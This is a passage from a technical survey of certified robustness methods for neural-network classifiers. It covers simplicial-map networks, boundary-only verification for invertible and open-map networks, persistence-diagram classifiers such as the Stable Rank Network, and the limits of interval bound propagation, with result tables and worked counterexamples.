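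The program never has to list these pieces. To find the piece that contains x, it sorts the barycentric coordinates of x from largest to smallest, and the order identifies the piece. If the sorted coordinates are b0, b1, …, bn, the coordinates in the smaller simplex are

b0 − b1, 2(b1 − b2), 3(b2 − b3), …, (n + 1)bn

For example, the point (½, ½) in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) has coordinates (½, ¼, ¼). After one subdivision they are (¼, 0, ¾), where ¾ is the coordinate for the triangle's centre, which is close to the point.

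Training begins on the undivided simplex, where the layer is equivalent to a linear classifier. After each subdivision, every new vertex starts with the average of the values at the corners it comes from, which leaves the function unchanged. This average counts a repeated value each time it occurs, which avoids the inconsistency in the 2021 lemma. Training then continues with more values to adjust.

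Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues evaluated the layer on generated two-class data sets of 500 points, holding out a fifth of the points for testing. The figures are average test accuracies over five runs.

| Inputs | No subdivision | One subdivision | Two subdivisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 91% | 89% |
| 3 | 84% | 81% | 83% |
| 4 | 87% | 85% | 83% |
| 5 | 87% | 87% | 76% |

Subdivision increases test accuracy only with two inputs. With five, a second subdivision reduces it by 11 percentage points, while the training loss falls almost to zero. The extra pieces give the layer more freedom than 400 training points can constrain. This complicates combining SIMAP with Theorem 3, which relies on repeated subdivision to make its band. A designer would have to hold the function fixed during those subdivisions instead of training it further.

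Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues also tried SIMAP on MNIST. They trained an ordinary convolutional network to reduce each image to four numbers, then used a SIMAP layer to classify them. Test accuracy was 97 per cent without subdivision and 98 per cent with one or two subdivisions, compared with 98 per cent for the convolutional network's own final layers. This is the closest the simplicial-map approach has come to a standard image benchmark, but the convolutional layers do most of the processing.

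For the same reason, a guarantee for the SIMAP layer would cover only the four numbers. Suppose the layer's inputs with different labels are at least s apart in this four-dimensional space, and the convolutional part has Lipschitz constant K. Images with different labels are then at least s/K apart. The designer would still have to analyse the rest of the network to bound K, using the Lipschitz methods for ordinary networks. If that bound is as loose as such bounds usually are, the guaranteed distance between images will be small.

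SIMAP is designed to make a network's decisions easier to interpret, and Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues do not test its robustness. More recent work on networks of this kind also has aims other than robustness. For instance, *Barycentric Neural Networks and Length-Weighted Persistent Entropy Loss* (2025) uses barycentric coordinates to represent continuous piecewise linear functions exactly, and uses these to approximate other functions.

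No one appears to have published a test of a simplicial-map network against adversarial attacks, or a certified accuracy for one on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or any other standard robustness benchmark. The research group's project page, the University of Seville's *Novel relationship between computational topology and neural networks*, lists three goals: a proof of robustness, a competitive and easy-to-use implementation, and applications to real-world problems. With the two repairs above, the proof is complete for small r. The group has since released code for the trainable network and for SIMAP, but neither release includes the band that makes the original construction robust.

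## When is it enough to check the boundary of the input set?

For some networks, a proof that covers only the boundary of the input set also covers the interior, so a verifier has a smaller set of inputs to examine. The restriction on these networks is milder than the one on simplicial-map networks, which are robust by construction, and it doesn't make them robust by itself. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) showed that checking the boundary is enough for invertible networks, which can be run backwards from output to input. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to a larger class. The idea comes from *Reach-Avoid Verification for Nonlinear Systems Based on Boundary Analysis*, an earlier paper on systems that change over time.

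The verifier receives an input set, such as an l∞ ball, and a safe set of outputs, and must prove that the network maps every input in the input set to an output in the safe set. Robustness is a special case in which the safe set consists of all lists of scores where the predicted class scores higher than every other class.

Set-boundary verification uses bound propagation. For a square of inputs, the program encloses the outputs of each of the four edges with intervals, zonotopes or any other sound method. If all four enclosures lie in the safe set, the claim holds for the whole square. Otherwise the program can cut the edges into shorter pieces and try again, or return "unknown".

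### Why the boundary can be enough

A set is open if every point in it has a small ball around it that lies in the set. A map is open if it sends every open set to an open set. A homeomorphism is a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous, so it can stretch and bend a set but can't tear, fold or flatten it. The homeomorphisms in this method have as many outputs as inputs.

Let X be a closed and bounded input set, N a continuous network that is also an open map, and Y the set of outputs of N on X. Take any boundary point y of Y. Since X is closed and bounded, so is Y, and therefore y = N(x) for some x in X. If x were in the interior of X, a small open ball around x would lie in X. The image of this ball would be an open set that contains y and lies in Y, so y would be in the interior of Y. This contradicts the choice of y, so x lies on the boundary of X.

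The same proof covers homeomorphisms, because a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets (Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem).

If the outputs of the boundary of X all lie in a convex safe set, then every output y in Y is safe. Because Y is bounded, any straight line through y leaves Y in both directions, each time at a boundary point of Y. Both points come from the boundary of X, so both are safe. Since y lies on the segment between them and the safe set is convex, y is safe too.

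The safe set for a robustness certificate is convex because each rival class contributes one linear inequality. The result then implies that every margin reaches its minimum over the ball on the boundary.

### Simply connected safe sets

Liang and colleagues require the safe set to be simply connected, a weaker condition than convexity. This means that the set is in one piece and any closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. Xue, She and Easwaran put the same condition on the target region in their paper on dynamical systems, *Under-approximating backward reachable sets by polytopes*.

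Requiring the safe set to be simply connected rules out holes in the plane, because a loop around a hole can't shrink to a point within the set. The following counterexample, which is not from the papers, shows that this condition is too weak in three dimensions. Let the safe set be the spherical shell of points at a distance between 1 and 2 from the origin. Any loop in the shell can slide around the hollow centre and shrink to a point, so the shell is simply connected. Let the network return its three inputs unchanged, and let the input set be the cube where each coordinate is between −1 and 1. Points on the cube's surface are between 1 and about 1.73 from the origin, so their outputs are all safe. But the cube's centre is the origin, which is unsafe, so the algorithm would wrongly return "safe".

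A correct condition is that every unsafe point can be joined to points arbitrarily far away by a path that avoids the safe set. If Y contained an unsafe point, that path would have to cross the boundary of Y, which is impossible because every boundary point is safe. Every closed convex safe set meets this condition, including the boxes in Liang and colleagues' experiments, so the gap doesn't affect their results.

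### Which networks qualify

Invertible residual networks and neural ODEs are homeomorphisms by design. In an invertible residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input, and the correction has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Two different inputs can't produce the same output, because their corrections differ by less than the inputs do. A neural ODE treats the input as the starting state of a differential equation and returns the state at a later time. Solutions that start at different points never meet, and solving the equation backwards recovers the input.

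For other networks with equally many inputs and outputs, Liang and colleagues compute the Jacobian, the matrix of the outputs' rates of change with respect to the inputs. If interval arithmetic shows that its determinant is nonzero throughout the input set, they conclude that the network is a homeomorphism there. Strictly speaking, this only proves that the network is one-to-one near each point. The map

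(x1, x2) → (e^x1 · cos x2, e^x1 · sin x2)

has a determinant that is never zero, but its outputs repeat whenever x2 increases by 2π. The papers don't discuss this gap, and it turns out to be harmless, since a map that is one-to-one near each point in this way is still open. The test needs derivatives, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks.

An MNIST classifier has far more inputs than outputs, so it can't be a homeomorphism, but it can be an open map. Liang and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that a network is open if it meets three conditions:

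- No layer is wider than the one before it.
- Every weight matrix has full rank, which here means that it can produce any list of values in the next layer.
- The activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, like the sigmoid or leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative z by a small positive number instead of replacing it with 0.

Each layer is then an open map, and so is the whole network, because a composition of open maps is open. The rank condition is easy to meet. In *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) point out that matrices without full rank make up a negligible share of all matrices, and that noise in the data and in training makes a network very unlikely to end up with one. The other two conditions exclude most image classifiers, which use ReLU and usually begin with a convolutional layer that has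 more outputs than the image has pixels.

### What these networks cannot represent

The width condition also limits what a network can learn. Suppose a bounded patch of inputs has label B and everything around it has label A. The margin of A over B is then positive around the patch and negative inside it, so the margin has a minimum inside the patch, which an open map can't have. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) shows more generally that if there are at least two inputs and no hidden layer is wider than the input, the network can't even approximate a function like x1² + x2², whose level sets are circles.

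Nguyen and colleagues prove a related result for activation functions that take every real value, such as leaky ReLU. Under the same width and rank conditions, the inputs that the network gives any one label form a connected region. If the true members of a class form two separate groups, a network that labels both groups correctly must also give that label to a path of inputs between them, including some that belong to other classes.

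Nguyen and colleagues looked for such a corridor in a network with one hidden layer of 784 leaky ReLU units. The training images were rotated copies of a single handwritten 1. The first class had rotations of up to 5 degrees, and the second had rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. The network fitted the training data perfectly. They then found a path between the two groups of the second class along which the network always predicted the second class, although the images in the middle looked like the first. The structure that makes verification easier can therefore create adversarial examples. However, the experiment didn't include a wider network for comparison, and wide networks have adversarial examples too.

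### The example network

No layer of the example network is wider than the one before, and its weight matrices have full rank. But ReLU is not strictly increasing, and f is constant on the left cell. It maps any open disc inside this cell to the set {1}, which is not open. The network is therefore not an open map, and Liang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it.

The conclusion still holds for this network, by an argument that is not in the papers. Replacing both ReLUs with leaky ReLUs of slope δ gives a network that meets all three conditions, so its margin has the same minimum over the square as over the four edges. As δ shrinks to zero, this margin converges uniformly to f on the square, and both minima converge to those of f. Since the two minima are equal for every δ, they are also equal for f. The same argument works for the margins of any ReLU network whose layers never widen,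 after a tiny change to any weight matrix that lacks full rank.

A verifier can therefore bound f on the edges alone. On the edge x1 = e, each unit's z ranges from −0.2 to 2e − 0.2, half the width of its range over the whole square. For e above 0.1, the upper lines of the linear relaxation are

h1 ≤ (2e − 0.2)(e + x2)/(2e)

h2 ≤ (2e − 0.2)(e − x2)/(2e)

and x2 cancels in their sum, which leaves f ≥ 1.2 − 2e. The bounds on the other three edges are at least as high. Linear relaxation on the edges thus certifies every e below 0.6, the exact robust radius, compared with 0.433 on the whole square. IBP doesn't improve at all. h1 and h2 reach their maxima at opposite ends of the edge x1 = e, so the interval bound is still 1.4 − 4e.

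One more hidden unit is enough to make the boundary check unsound. Take the margin

p = ReLU(x1 − 0.2) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(0.2 − x1 − x2) − 0.1

on the square with e = 0.4. It is 0.1 at the given input (0, 0) and at least 0.1 everywhere on the edges, but −0.1 at the point (0.2, 0). A program that checked only the edges would certify a network with a counterexample inside the square.

### Discarding part of the input set

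A network that is not a homeomorphism on the whole input set X may still be one on part of it. Suppose A is such a part and lies in the interior of X. The verifier can skip the interior of A and bound the outputs for the rest of X, including the boundary of A. If those outputs all lie in a convex safe set, then by the boundary argument the outputs for the interior of A do too.

Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, seven tanh units and two outputs. They divide the input square into 40,000 small boxes and find that the Jacobian's determinant is nonzero on 31,473 of them. Those boxes can be dropped unless they touch the edge of the square, which leaves 9,071 boxes to bound. The program first has to test the determinant on every box, which offsets part of the saving.

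In a timed example from the 2023 paper, the program discarded 46 per cent of the input set. Finding the part to discard took 10.4 seconds and bounding the rest took 25.2 seconds, for a total of 35.6 seconds. Bounding the whole set took 47.3 seconds, so the method saved about a quarter of the time.

### Experiments on invertible networks

Liang and colleagues ran each bounding tool on the whole input set and on its boundary, dividing them into smaller and smaller pieces until the proof succeeded. The times in the table include the failed attempts with larger pieces. The two neural ODEs come from *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022).

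| Network | Inputs | Tool | Whole set | Boundary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, spiral | 2 | CORA | 49 pieces, 1,856 s | 16 pieces, 516 s |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 10 | 2 | polynomial zonotopes | 64 pieces, 306 s | 20 pieces, 86 s |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 5 | 3 | polynomial zonotopes | 8 pieces, 6.4–6.7 s | 6 faces, 4.1–4.4 s |
| Neural ODE, cart and pole | 12 | CORA | not proved without cuts | 24 faces, 7,401 s |

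The boundary method is about 72 per cent faster on the first two networks and 35 per cent faster on the third, because it needs fewer cuts. Cutting each side of a square into n parts gives n² small squares and 4n edge pieces, so the boundary has more pieces than the square when n is below 4. The times for the second network follow these counts closely. The boundary took 3.8 times as long as the whole square with no cuts, nearly the same time at n = 4, and 77 per cent as long at n = 5. The boundary result was tight enough for a proof at n = 5, while the whole square needed n = 8.

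These networks are fairly easy test cases. When the second network's inputs range from −1 to 1, neither output changes by more than 0.001. Liang and colleagues also don't compare their method with α,β-CROWN's branch and bound, which chooses where to split instead of dividing everything evenly.

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, independently tested the boundary method on neural ODEs with two and five inputs, without cuts. CORA's enclosures became tighter in every projection they report. By their size measure, the enclosure for the two-input system shrank from 1.61 to 1.15, and the smallest improvement for the five-input system was from 1.13 to 1.08. The runs took 3.6 and 8.3 times as long, roughly in proportion to the number of faces (4 and 10). Using the boundary did not improve the results of the fastest interval method they tested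 on the five-input system.

That interval method relies on a different structural property. If every output of a system rises with every input, the outputs at two opposite corners of a box bound all the outputs over that box. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) presents an architecture based on a more flexible version of this property, which makes it possible to bound the network's output with two forward passes.

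### Experiments on open maps

For the larger class of networks, Liang and colleagues measured how much the boundary method narrows the output intervals. They tested six networks with random weights, each at two or three input radii. DeepZ is a tool that propagates zonotopes.

| Layer widths | Tool | Average reduction in output width |
|---|---|---|
| 4-4-3-3-2 | IBP | 7–9% |
| 4-4-3-3-2 | DeepZ | 10–13% |
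| 5-4-4-3-3-2 | IBP | 6–11% |
| 5-4-4-3-3-2 | DeepZ | 11–18% |
| 50 down to 10, in steps of 5 | DeepZ | 7–13% |
| 50 down to 10, in steps of 4 | DeepZ | 8–23% |
| 80 down to 60, in steps of 4 | DeepZ | 2–4% |
| 80 down to 62, in steps of 3 | DeepZ | 3–6% |

Liang and colleagues claim average reductions of 25 to 40 per cent for DeepZ, but their tables show only 2 to 23 per cent. They report no running times for these comparisons. The networks don't classify anything, so the results don't show how many more certificates the tighter intervals would give.

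The reductions are larger for Verisig 2.0, which encloses outputs with polynomials and error terms. On the two smallest networks, checking only the boundary made the intervals 24 to 81 per cent narrower. The running time ranged from a tenth of the original to about double. In five of the six tests, the boundary version used lower-degree polynomials, which take less time to compute.

### Images

An l∞ ball around an MNIST image is a box in 784 dimensions, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Each of its 1,568 faces fixes one pixel and leaves the other 783 free. The estimates below, which are not from the papers, suggest that checking only the boundary helps very little for such a box.

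The radius of a first-layer unit's IBP interval is a sum with one term per pixel, and fixing a pixel removes its term. If the weights are similar in size, this narrows the interval by about 0.13 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the two-input example. A certificate would require a successful bound on all 1,568 faces, so the verifier would do 1,568 times the work for almost the same bounds. The gain was also small for the networks with 80 inputs, where using 160 faces reduced the output width by at most 6 per cent.

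Finer cuts don't help either. Cutting each side of a d-dimensional box into n parts gives n^d small boxes and 2d·n^(d−1) boundary pieces. The boundary has fewer pieces only when n exceeds 2d, so each of the 784 sides would have to be cut into more than 1,568 parts.

The method is more plausible for the narrow layers near the end of a network. Liang and colleagues show how to start from a hidden layer by enclosing its outputs in a box and checking only the box's boundary. Their example network has layers of 2, 4, 3 and 2 units. Because it widens at the first step, they bound the four-unit layer with ordinary IBP and then propagate the 8 faces of the resulting four-dimensional box. This makes the two output intervals 5 and 10 per cent narrower than IBP alone. An image classifier whose last layers meet the three conditions could use the same technique, but its final bounds would still depend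 on how tightly another method bounded the earlier layers.

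## Can persistent homology certify a prediction?

Persistent homology can certify a prediction if the classifier works from the shape of a set of points and every step from the points to the scores has a known Lipschitz constant. Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations*, built such a classifier, the Stable Rank Network. It uses the Lipschitz margin certificate, so it needs neither a search through cells nor bound propagation. However, the guarantee covers movements of the points up to a certain size, so it doesn't apply directly to changes in an image's pixels.

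### Growing balls and persistence diagrams

A point cloud is a finite set of points, such as the output of a laser scanner. Persistent homology places a ball of radius r around every point and tracks the shape of the balls' union as r grows. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (Bagchi, Majhi and colleagues, 2026) shows this for 12 points scattered near a circle. At r = 0.10 the balls are all separate, and by r = 0.33 they have merged into one piece. At r = 0.39 they close into a ring around an empty middle, which fills in at r = 0.98.

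The loop is born at 0.39 and dies at 0.98, so the persistence diagram for loops contains the point (0.39, 0.98). The loop's lifetime is the difference, 0.59. A second diagram records how the separate pieces merge. Features with short lifetimes lie close to the diagonal, the line where birth equals death.

The bottleneck distance compares two diagrams by matching their points. The distance between two matched points is the difference in their births or in their deaths, whichever is larger. A point can also stay unmatched, in which case we use its distance from the diagonal, which is half its lifetime. The bottleneck distance is the largest of these distances in the matching that makes the largest one as small as possible.

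For example, if the 12 points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring balls touch at r = 0.26 and the middle fills in at r = 1. Pairing this loop, (0.26, 1), with the loop from the scattered points gives a distance of 0.13. Leaving both unpaired would give 0.37, so the bottleneck distance between the two loop diagrams is 0.13.

### The stability theorem

Suppose that every point of a cloud moves by at most δ. A ball of radius r around a point's old position then lies inside the ball of radius r + δ around its new position, and the same is true in reverse. The old union of balls therefore fits inside the new one after a delay of at most δ, and vice versa. Births and deaths can shift by at most δ, and only features with lifetimes of at most 2δ can appear or vanish. This gives

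bottleneck distance between the diagrams ≤ δ

*Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (2012) proves results of this kind for several ways of turning a point cloud into a simplicial complex. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) states the theorem's bound for growing balls as the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other. Many programs instead use the Rips complex, which fills in a triangle once its three corners are close enough together. The bound is then twice the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which depends only on the distances within each cloud. If every point moves by at most δ, this bound is at most 2δ.

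Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole cloud leaves its diagram unchanged. A certificate based on the diagram therefore covers any such motion combined with small movements of the individual points. A bound-propagation verifier would normally check an l∞ ball around the points' coordinates, which contains no large rotation.

### The Stable Rank Network

An ordinary network that takes a persistence diagram as input can have a very large Lipschitz constant, which makes the diagram's stability of little use. Agerberg and colleagues avoid this by limiting the constant both when they convert the diagram into a list of numbers and when they classify that list.

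The first step uses the stable rank, which gives, for each distance t, the smallest number of points in any diagram within distance t of the given one. This number falls as t grows because more points can be deleted. With the bottleneck distance, a point can be deleted once t reaches half its lifetime, so a list of half-lifetimes in decreasing order contains the same information. For the 12 scattered points, the list is 0.295 followed by zeros.

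If two diagrams are within bottleneck distance ε, the births and deaths of paired points differ by at most ε, so their half-lifetimes differ by at most ε. An unpaired point has a half-lifetime of at most ε. Sorting doesn't increase the largest difference, so no entry of the sorted list changes by more than ε, and this step has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The network can also learn to stretch the scale of the diagram before computing lifetimes. The Lipschitz constant is then the steepest slope of the stretching function. Agerberg and colleagues found that stretching made little difference to accuracy and report results without it. Without stretching, the network receives only the loops' lifetimes, not when they appear.

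The second step uses l∞-distance neurons, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. In an ordinary unit, a change of ε in every input can change the weighted sum by ε times the total size of the weights. An l∞-distance neuron instead computes

u = max over i of |x_i − w_i| + b

where the numbers w_i and b are trainable. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does any |x_i − w_i|, nor their maximum. Each neuron therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the l∞ distance, and so does a network made of them, however many layers it has.

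Agerberg and colleagues use five layers, with 1,200, 700, 300, 80 and 5 units. After each layer, they subtract each feature's mean but skip the usual division by its standard deviation, because dividing by a small number would amplify differences.

The scores therefore change by at most K times the bottleneck distance, and here K = 1. For a margin M, the Lipschitz margin certificate covers every bottleneck distance below M/(2K). A margin of 0.4 gives a certified radius of 0.2.

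The paper prints the certificate's inequality backwards, claiming robustness for every ε ≥ M/(2K). In the example, that would guarantee the label at a distance of 5 but not at 0.1. The experiments use the correct direction, since a test image (here a point cloud) counts as certified at ε only if its certified radius is above ε.

Each certificate takes a single run of the network, as with the Lipschitz-bounded networks that Brau and colleagues describe, but the persistence diagram has to be computed first.

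### Results on ORBIT5K

ORBIT5K is a generated benchmark of 5,000 point clouds with 1,000 points each. Each cloud starts from a random point in the unit square and follows the rule

x_next = x + a·y(1 − y) mod 1

y_next = y + a·x_next(1 − x_next) mod 1

where "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The parameter a is 2.5, 3.5, 4.0, 4.1 or 4.3, and the classifier has to identify which. Some values leave large holes in the cloud, which appear as long-lived loops in the diagram.

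Agerberg and colleagues compared their network with PersLay, an earlier network that learns its own representation of persistence diagrams. They reimplemented PersLay so both networks used only the loop diagrams. PersLay has no certificate, so they attacked it by adding points near the diagonal, then adjusting the diagram to increase PersLay's loss while keeping the bottleneck distance small.

| Bottleneck radius | Stable Rank Network, certified accuracy | PersLay, accuracy under attack |
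|---|---|---|
| 0 (unchanged diagrams) | 79.6% | 84.4% |
| 0.00001 | 79.6% | 27.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.8% | 27.4% |
| 0.1 | 74.6% | 24.8% |
| 1 | 51.3% | 24.8% |

In the rows below the first, the Stable Rank Network's figures are lower bounds on its robust accuracy, and PersLay's are upper bounds, since a stronger attack might succeed more often. So the Stable Rank Network's robust accuracy is higher by at least 51.4 percentage points at radius 0.01 and 26.5 at radius 1. PersLay is 4.8 points more accurate on unchanged diagrams.

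The attack's success at such a tiny radius probably depends on the added points. A new point next to the diagonal adds almost nothing to the bottleneck distance. But the reimplemented PersLay computes 25 features for each point and keeps the five largest values of each feature, so one such point can change its output considerably. In the Stable Rank Network, the same point adds only a number close to zero to the list of half-lifetimes.

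The attack changes diagrams directly, which weakens the comparison. The resulting diagram may not come from any point cloud close to the original, or from any point cloud at all, so the results don't show that an attacker could fool PersLay by moving the points a tiny distance. The certificate doesn't have this problem because it covers every diagram within the radius, including those that come from point clouds.

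The certified radii also need converting to distances in the unit square, because Agerberg and colleagues multiplied the diagrams' coordinates by 1,000. A certified radius of 1 therefore allows every point to move by just under 0.001. This assumes that the diagrams record radii, as the paper's definition implies. Some software records squared radii, which need a different conversion. If 1,000 points are scattered at random over the square, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.016, or about sixteen times the certified movement.

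The certified radius of 1 is more impressive when compared with the distances between diagrams. On the scaled diagrams, the average bottleneck distance ranges from 0.9 to 5.0 within a class and from 2.7 to 19.4 between classes. If a classifier labels two diagrams from different classes correctly, their robust radii can't add up to more than the distance between them. For a typical pair from the two closest classes, the radii could therefore average at most about 1.4, and a radius of 1 is a large fraction of that maximum.

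### Added points, missing points and pixels

The certificate is much less useful if an attacker can add or remove points. Suppose the attacker adds a thirteenth point at the centre of the 12 evenly spaced ones. Its ball meets the ring at r = 0.5 and divides the hole into 12 small gaps, which all close by r = 0.52. The original loop now dies at 0.52 instead of 1, and eleven short-lived loops appear. The bottleneck distance from the original diagram is 0.37, well outside the certified radius of 0.2 in the earlier example. Removing one of the 12 points instead delays the loop's birth from 0.26 to 0.5, a distance of 0.24, also outside the radius. The predicted label may stay the same after either change, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

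*Robust Persistence Diagrams using Reproducing Kernels* (2020) also describes how outliers sharply reduce the main loop's persistence and create spurious loops. *Topological Data Analysis for Multivariate Time Series Data* (2022) argues that a stability theorem matters little in practice when the data contain outliers. This objection is fair for a scanner that produces stray points, but it is weaker if the number of points is fixed and the only uncertainty is a small measurement error in each position.

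Vishwanath, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2022) propose a remedy in *Robust Topological Inference in the Presence of Outliers*. The union of growing balls consists of all locations within distance r of the cloud. To replace this distance, they divide the data into groups, measure the distance from a location to each group, and take the median. One outlier affects only one group, so it has little influence on the median. Their theorems concern how well the resulting diagrams estimate the shape underlying a random sample. A certified classifier would also need a bound on how far a given number of added points can move the diagram.

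The Stable Rank Network's experiments use point clouds, and its radii don't cover changes to an image's pixels. In principle, a program could compute a diagram from an image by adding pixels in order of brightness. *Stabilizing the unstable output of persistent homology computations* (2015) gives a theorem that bounds the bottleneck distance between the diagrams of two functions by the largest difference between the functions. Changing every pixel by at most ε would then move the diagram by at most ε, and the rest of the certificate would work as before.

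A classifier that uses only the persistence diagram would lose information. Turning an image of a 6 upside down produces a 9 with the same diagram, so such a classifier cannot tell the two apart. Adding the original pixels as a second input would solve this, but the designer would then also need a Lipschitz bound for the part of the network that processes them.

### Certified topological classifiers in 2026

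Later methods reach higher accuracy on ORBIT5K, but their certificates have a different meaning. *A Closed-Form Persistence-Landmark Pipeline for Certified Point-Cloud and Graph Classification* (Majhi, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes PLACE, which turns each diagram into a vector by measuring how close its points are to a fixed grid of landmarks and adding up the results. PLACE reaches 87.2 per cent accuracy on ORBIT5K. Its successor PALACE, described in *A Closed-Form Adaptive-Landmark Kernel for Certified Point-Cloud and Graph Classification* (Majhi, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), chooses the landmarks from the training data and reaches 91.3 per cent.

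PLACE's certificate applies to a simpler classifier, which assigns each vector to the class with the nearest average. These averages come from a finite training sample, so they differ from the population averages. The certificate guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that this difference doesn't affect the label. The theorem excludes a band around the boundaries between classes, despite the claim in the paper's introduction that the guarantee covers every input.

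This certificate covers sampling error in the training set, not perturbations of the input. It also doesn't ensure accuracy. It succeeds on DHFR, a set of chemical compounds, although the nearest-average classifier labels only about 59.5 per cent of them correctly. It fails on ORBIT5K, where PLACE reaches 87.2 per cent accuracy with a different classifier, a linear support vector machine, so that result has no certificate of either kind.

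Bagchi and colleagues add a guarantee against perturbations. Suppose that the vector sums the responses to the n points of a diagram, and that each response has Lipschitz constant L. If M is how much closer the nearest class average is than a rival's, and s1 and s2 bound the sampling errors of the two averages, the label holds at every bottleneck distance below

(M − s1 − s2) / (2nL)

With several rivals, the smallest such value applies. For M = 0.4, sampling errors of 0.05 each and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.15 if diagrams are limited to one point and 0.0015 if they can have up to 100. The factor n appears because small movements of many points can add up in the sum. The Stable Rank Network avoids this factor by keeping the half-lifetimes separate and measuring only the largest change.

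This guarantee applies to the classifier that uses the population averages, and it holds only at the chosen confidence level. If the classifier instead uses averages computed from the training data, the same argument works without s1 and s2 and gives an ordinary certificate. Bagchi and colleagues treat classification as a secondary application, and their simulations examine statistical tests and confidence sets. The figures from Agerberg and colleagues therefore seem to be the only published certified accuracies against perturbations for a classifier of persistence diagrams.

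### Measurements that don't certify anything

Much research on topology and neural networks measures shapes without proving anything about robustness. In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) tracked how a network's layers change the shape of each class, using Betti numbers, which count a set's separate pieces, loops and higher-dimensional holes. In one example, the data for one class form five discs in a square, and a ReLU network with three units per layer gradually merges them into one piece.

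In more than 10,000 experiments, Naitzat and colleagues found that well-trained networks almost always reduced each class to a single piece without holes, and that ReLU networks did so in fewer layers than tanh networks. These results describe what the layers do to a class as a whole, but not how close any input is to the decision boundary. For example, discs of radius 1 and 0.001 have the same Betti numbers, but if each disc is the region with label A, the robust radius at its centre is 1 for the first and 0.001 for the second.

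Betti numbers are also computed from a finite sample of points, so they can miss a small region with a different label if no sample point falls inside it. Even the exact Betti numbers of the whole decision region would not give a radius, because stretching or shrinking the region does not change them.

Other measurements describe how a network responds to a single input. *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) computes persistent homology on a graph of the network's activations. A detector could use this to flag inputs with unusual persistence diagrams, but like any defence tested only against known attacks, it could miss an input that changes the label.

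The stability theorem could make such a detector part of a certificate, but the designer would need to bound how far a small input change can move the activations. For an ordinary network, that requires the Lipschitz bounds or bound propagation that the topological measurement was supposed to replace.

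## What can bound propagation not prove?

Bound propagation can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. The two-input example network has a robust radius of 0.6, but IBP certifies only 0.35 and linear relaxation about 0.433. Another network may compute the same function in a way that is easier to bound, so such a gap shows a limit of the method itself only if it occurs for every network that performs the task.

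Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, give two ReLU networks for a function that is 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. On the interval from 0 to 1, IBP returns the exact range [0, 1] for one of them and [0, 1.5] for the other. Another pair of formulas for this function shows how that can happen:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

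1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

For x between 0 and 2, IBP returns [0, 1] for the upper formula, whose outer ReLU cuts off the impossible values below 0. It returns [−1, 2] for the lower formula because it loses the correlation between the two ReLU terms.

### Networks that intervals can prove

Baader and colleagues prove that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set, and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in that set. A single point is also a box, so the network approximates f itself to within δ.

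The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 or less and builds a small network for each slice. Each network clips its output to between zero and the slice's height, so IBP's bounds on that output are off by at most that height. IBP gives exactly the slice's height on a box where f lies well above the slice, and exactly zero where f lies well below it. So only four slices can add error, two at each end of f's range on the box.

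If a task has a robust classifier with a margin of at least 0.1 throughout every relevant ball, applying the theorem to the margin with δ = 0.05 gives a network that IBP alone can certify on all those balls. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to almost every activation function in use. The extension requires only that copies of the function can be combined into a non-decreasing curve that levels off on both sides, as ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) does. Multiplying the input of such a curve by a large constant makes it close to a step, and steps are enough for the construction.

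These theorems don't give a practical way to build the network. The constructions grow exponentially, and Wang and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient construction exists. An efficient construction would also give an efficient way to approximate the range of any network, which is at least as hard as complete verification. For a network with outputs between 0 and 1, estimating the range to within ½ is trivial, but estimating it to within any smaller tolerance is hard.

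### Three points on a line

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a result that seems to contradict this. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with label A at 0 and label B at −2 and 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the best possible classifier gives each point's label to every input less than 1 away from it. There is no ReLU network, of any depth or shape, for which IBP can prove this for all three points at every distance below 1.

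Networks that are this robust do exist. One of them has the margin

f = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

which is just 1 − |x|. It is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. Mirman and colleagues show that one hidden layer is enough to do the same for any finite set of points on a line with two labels.

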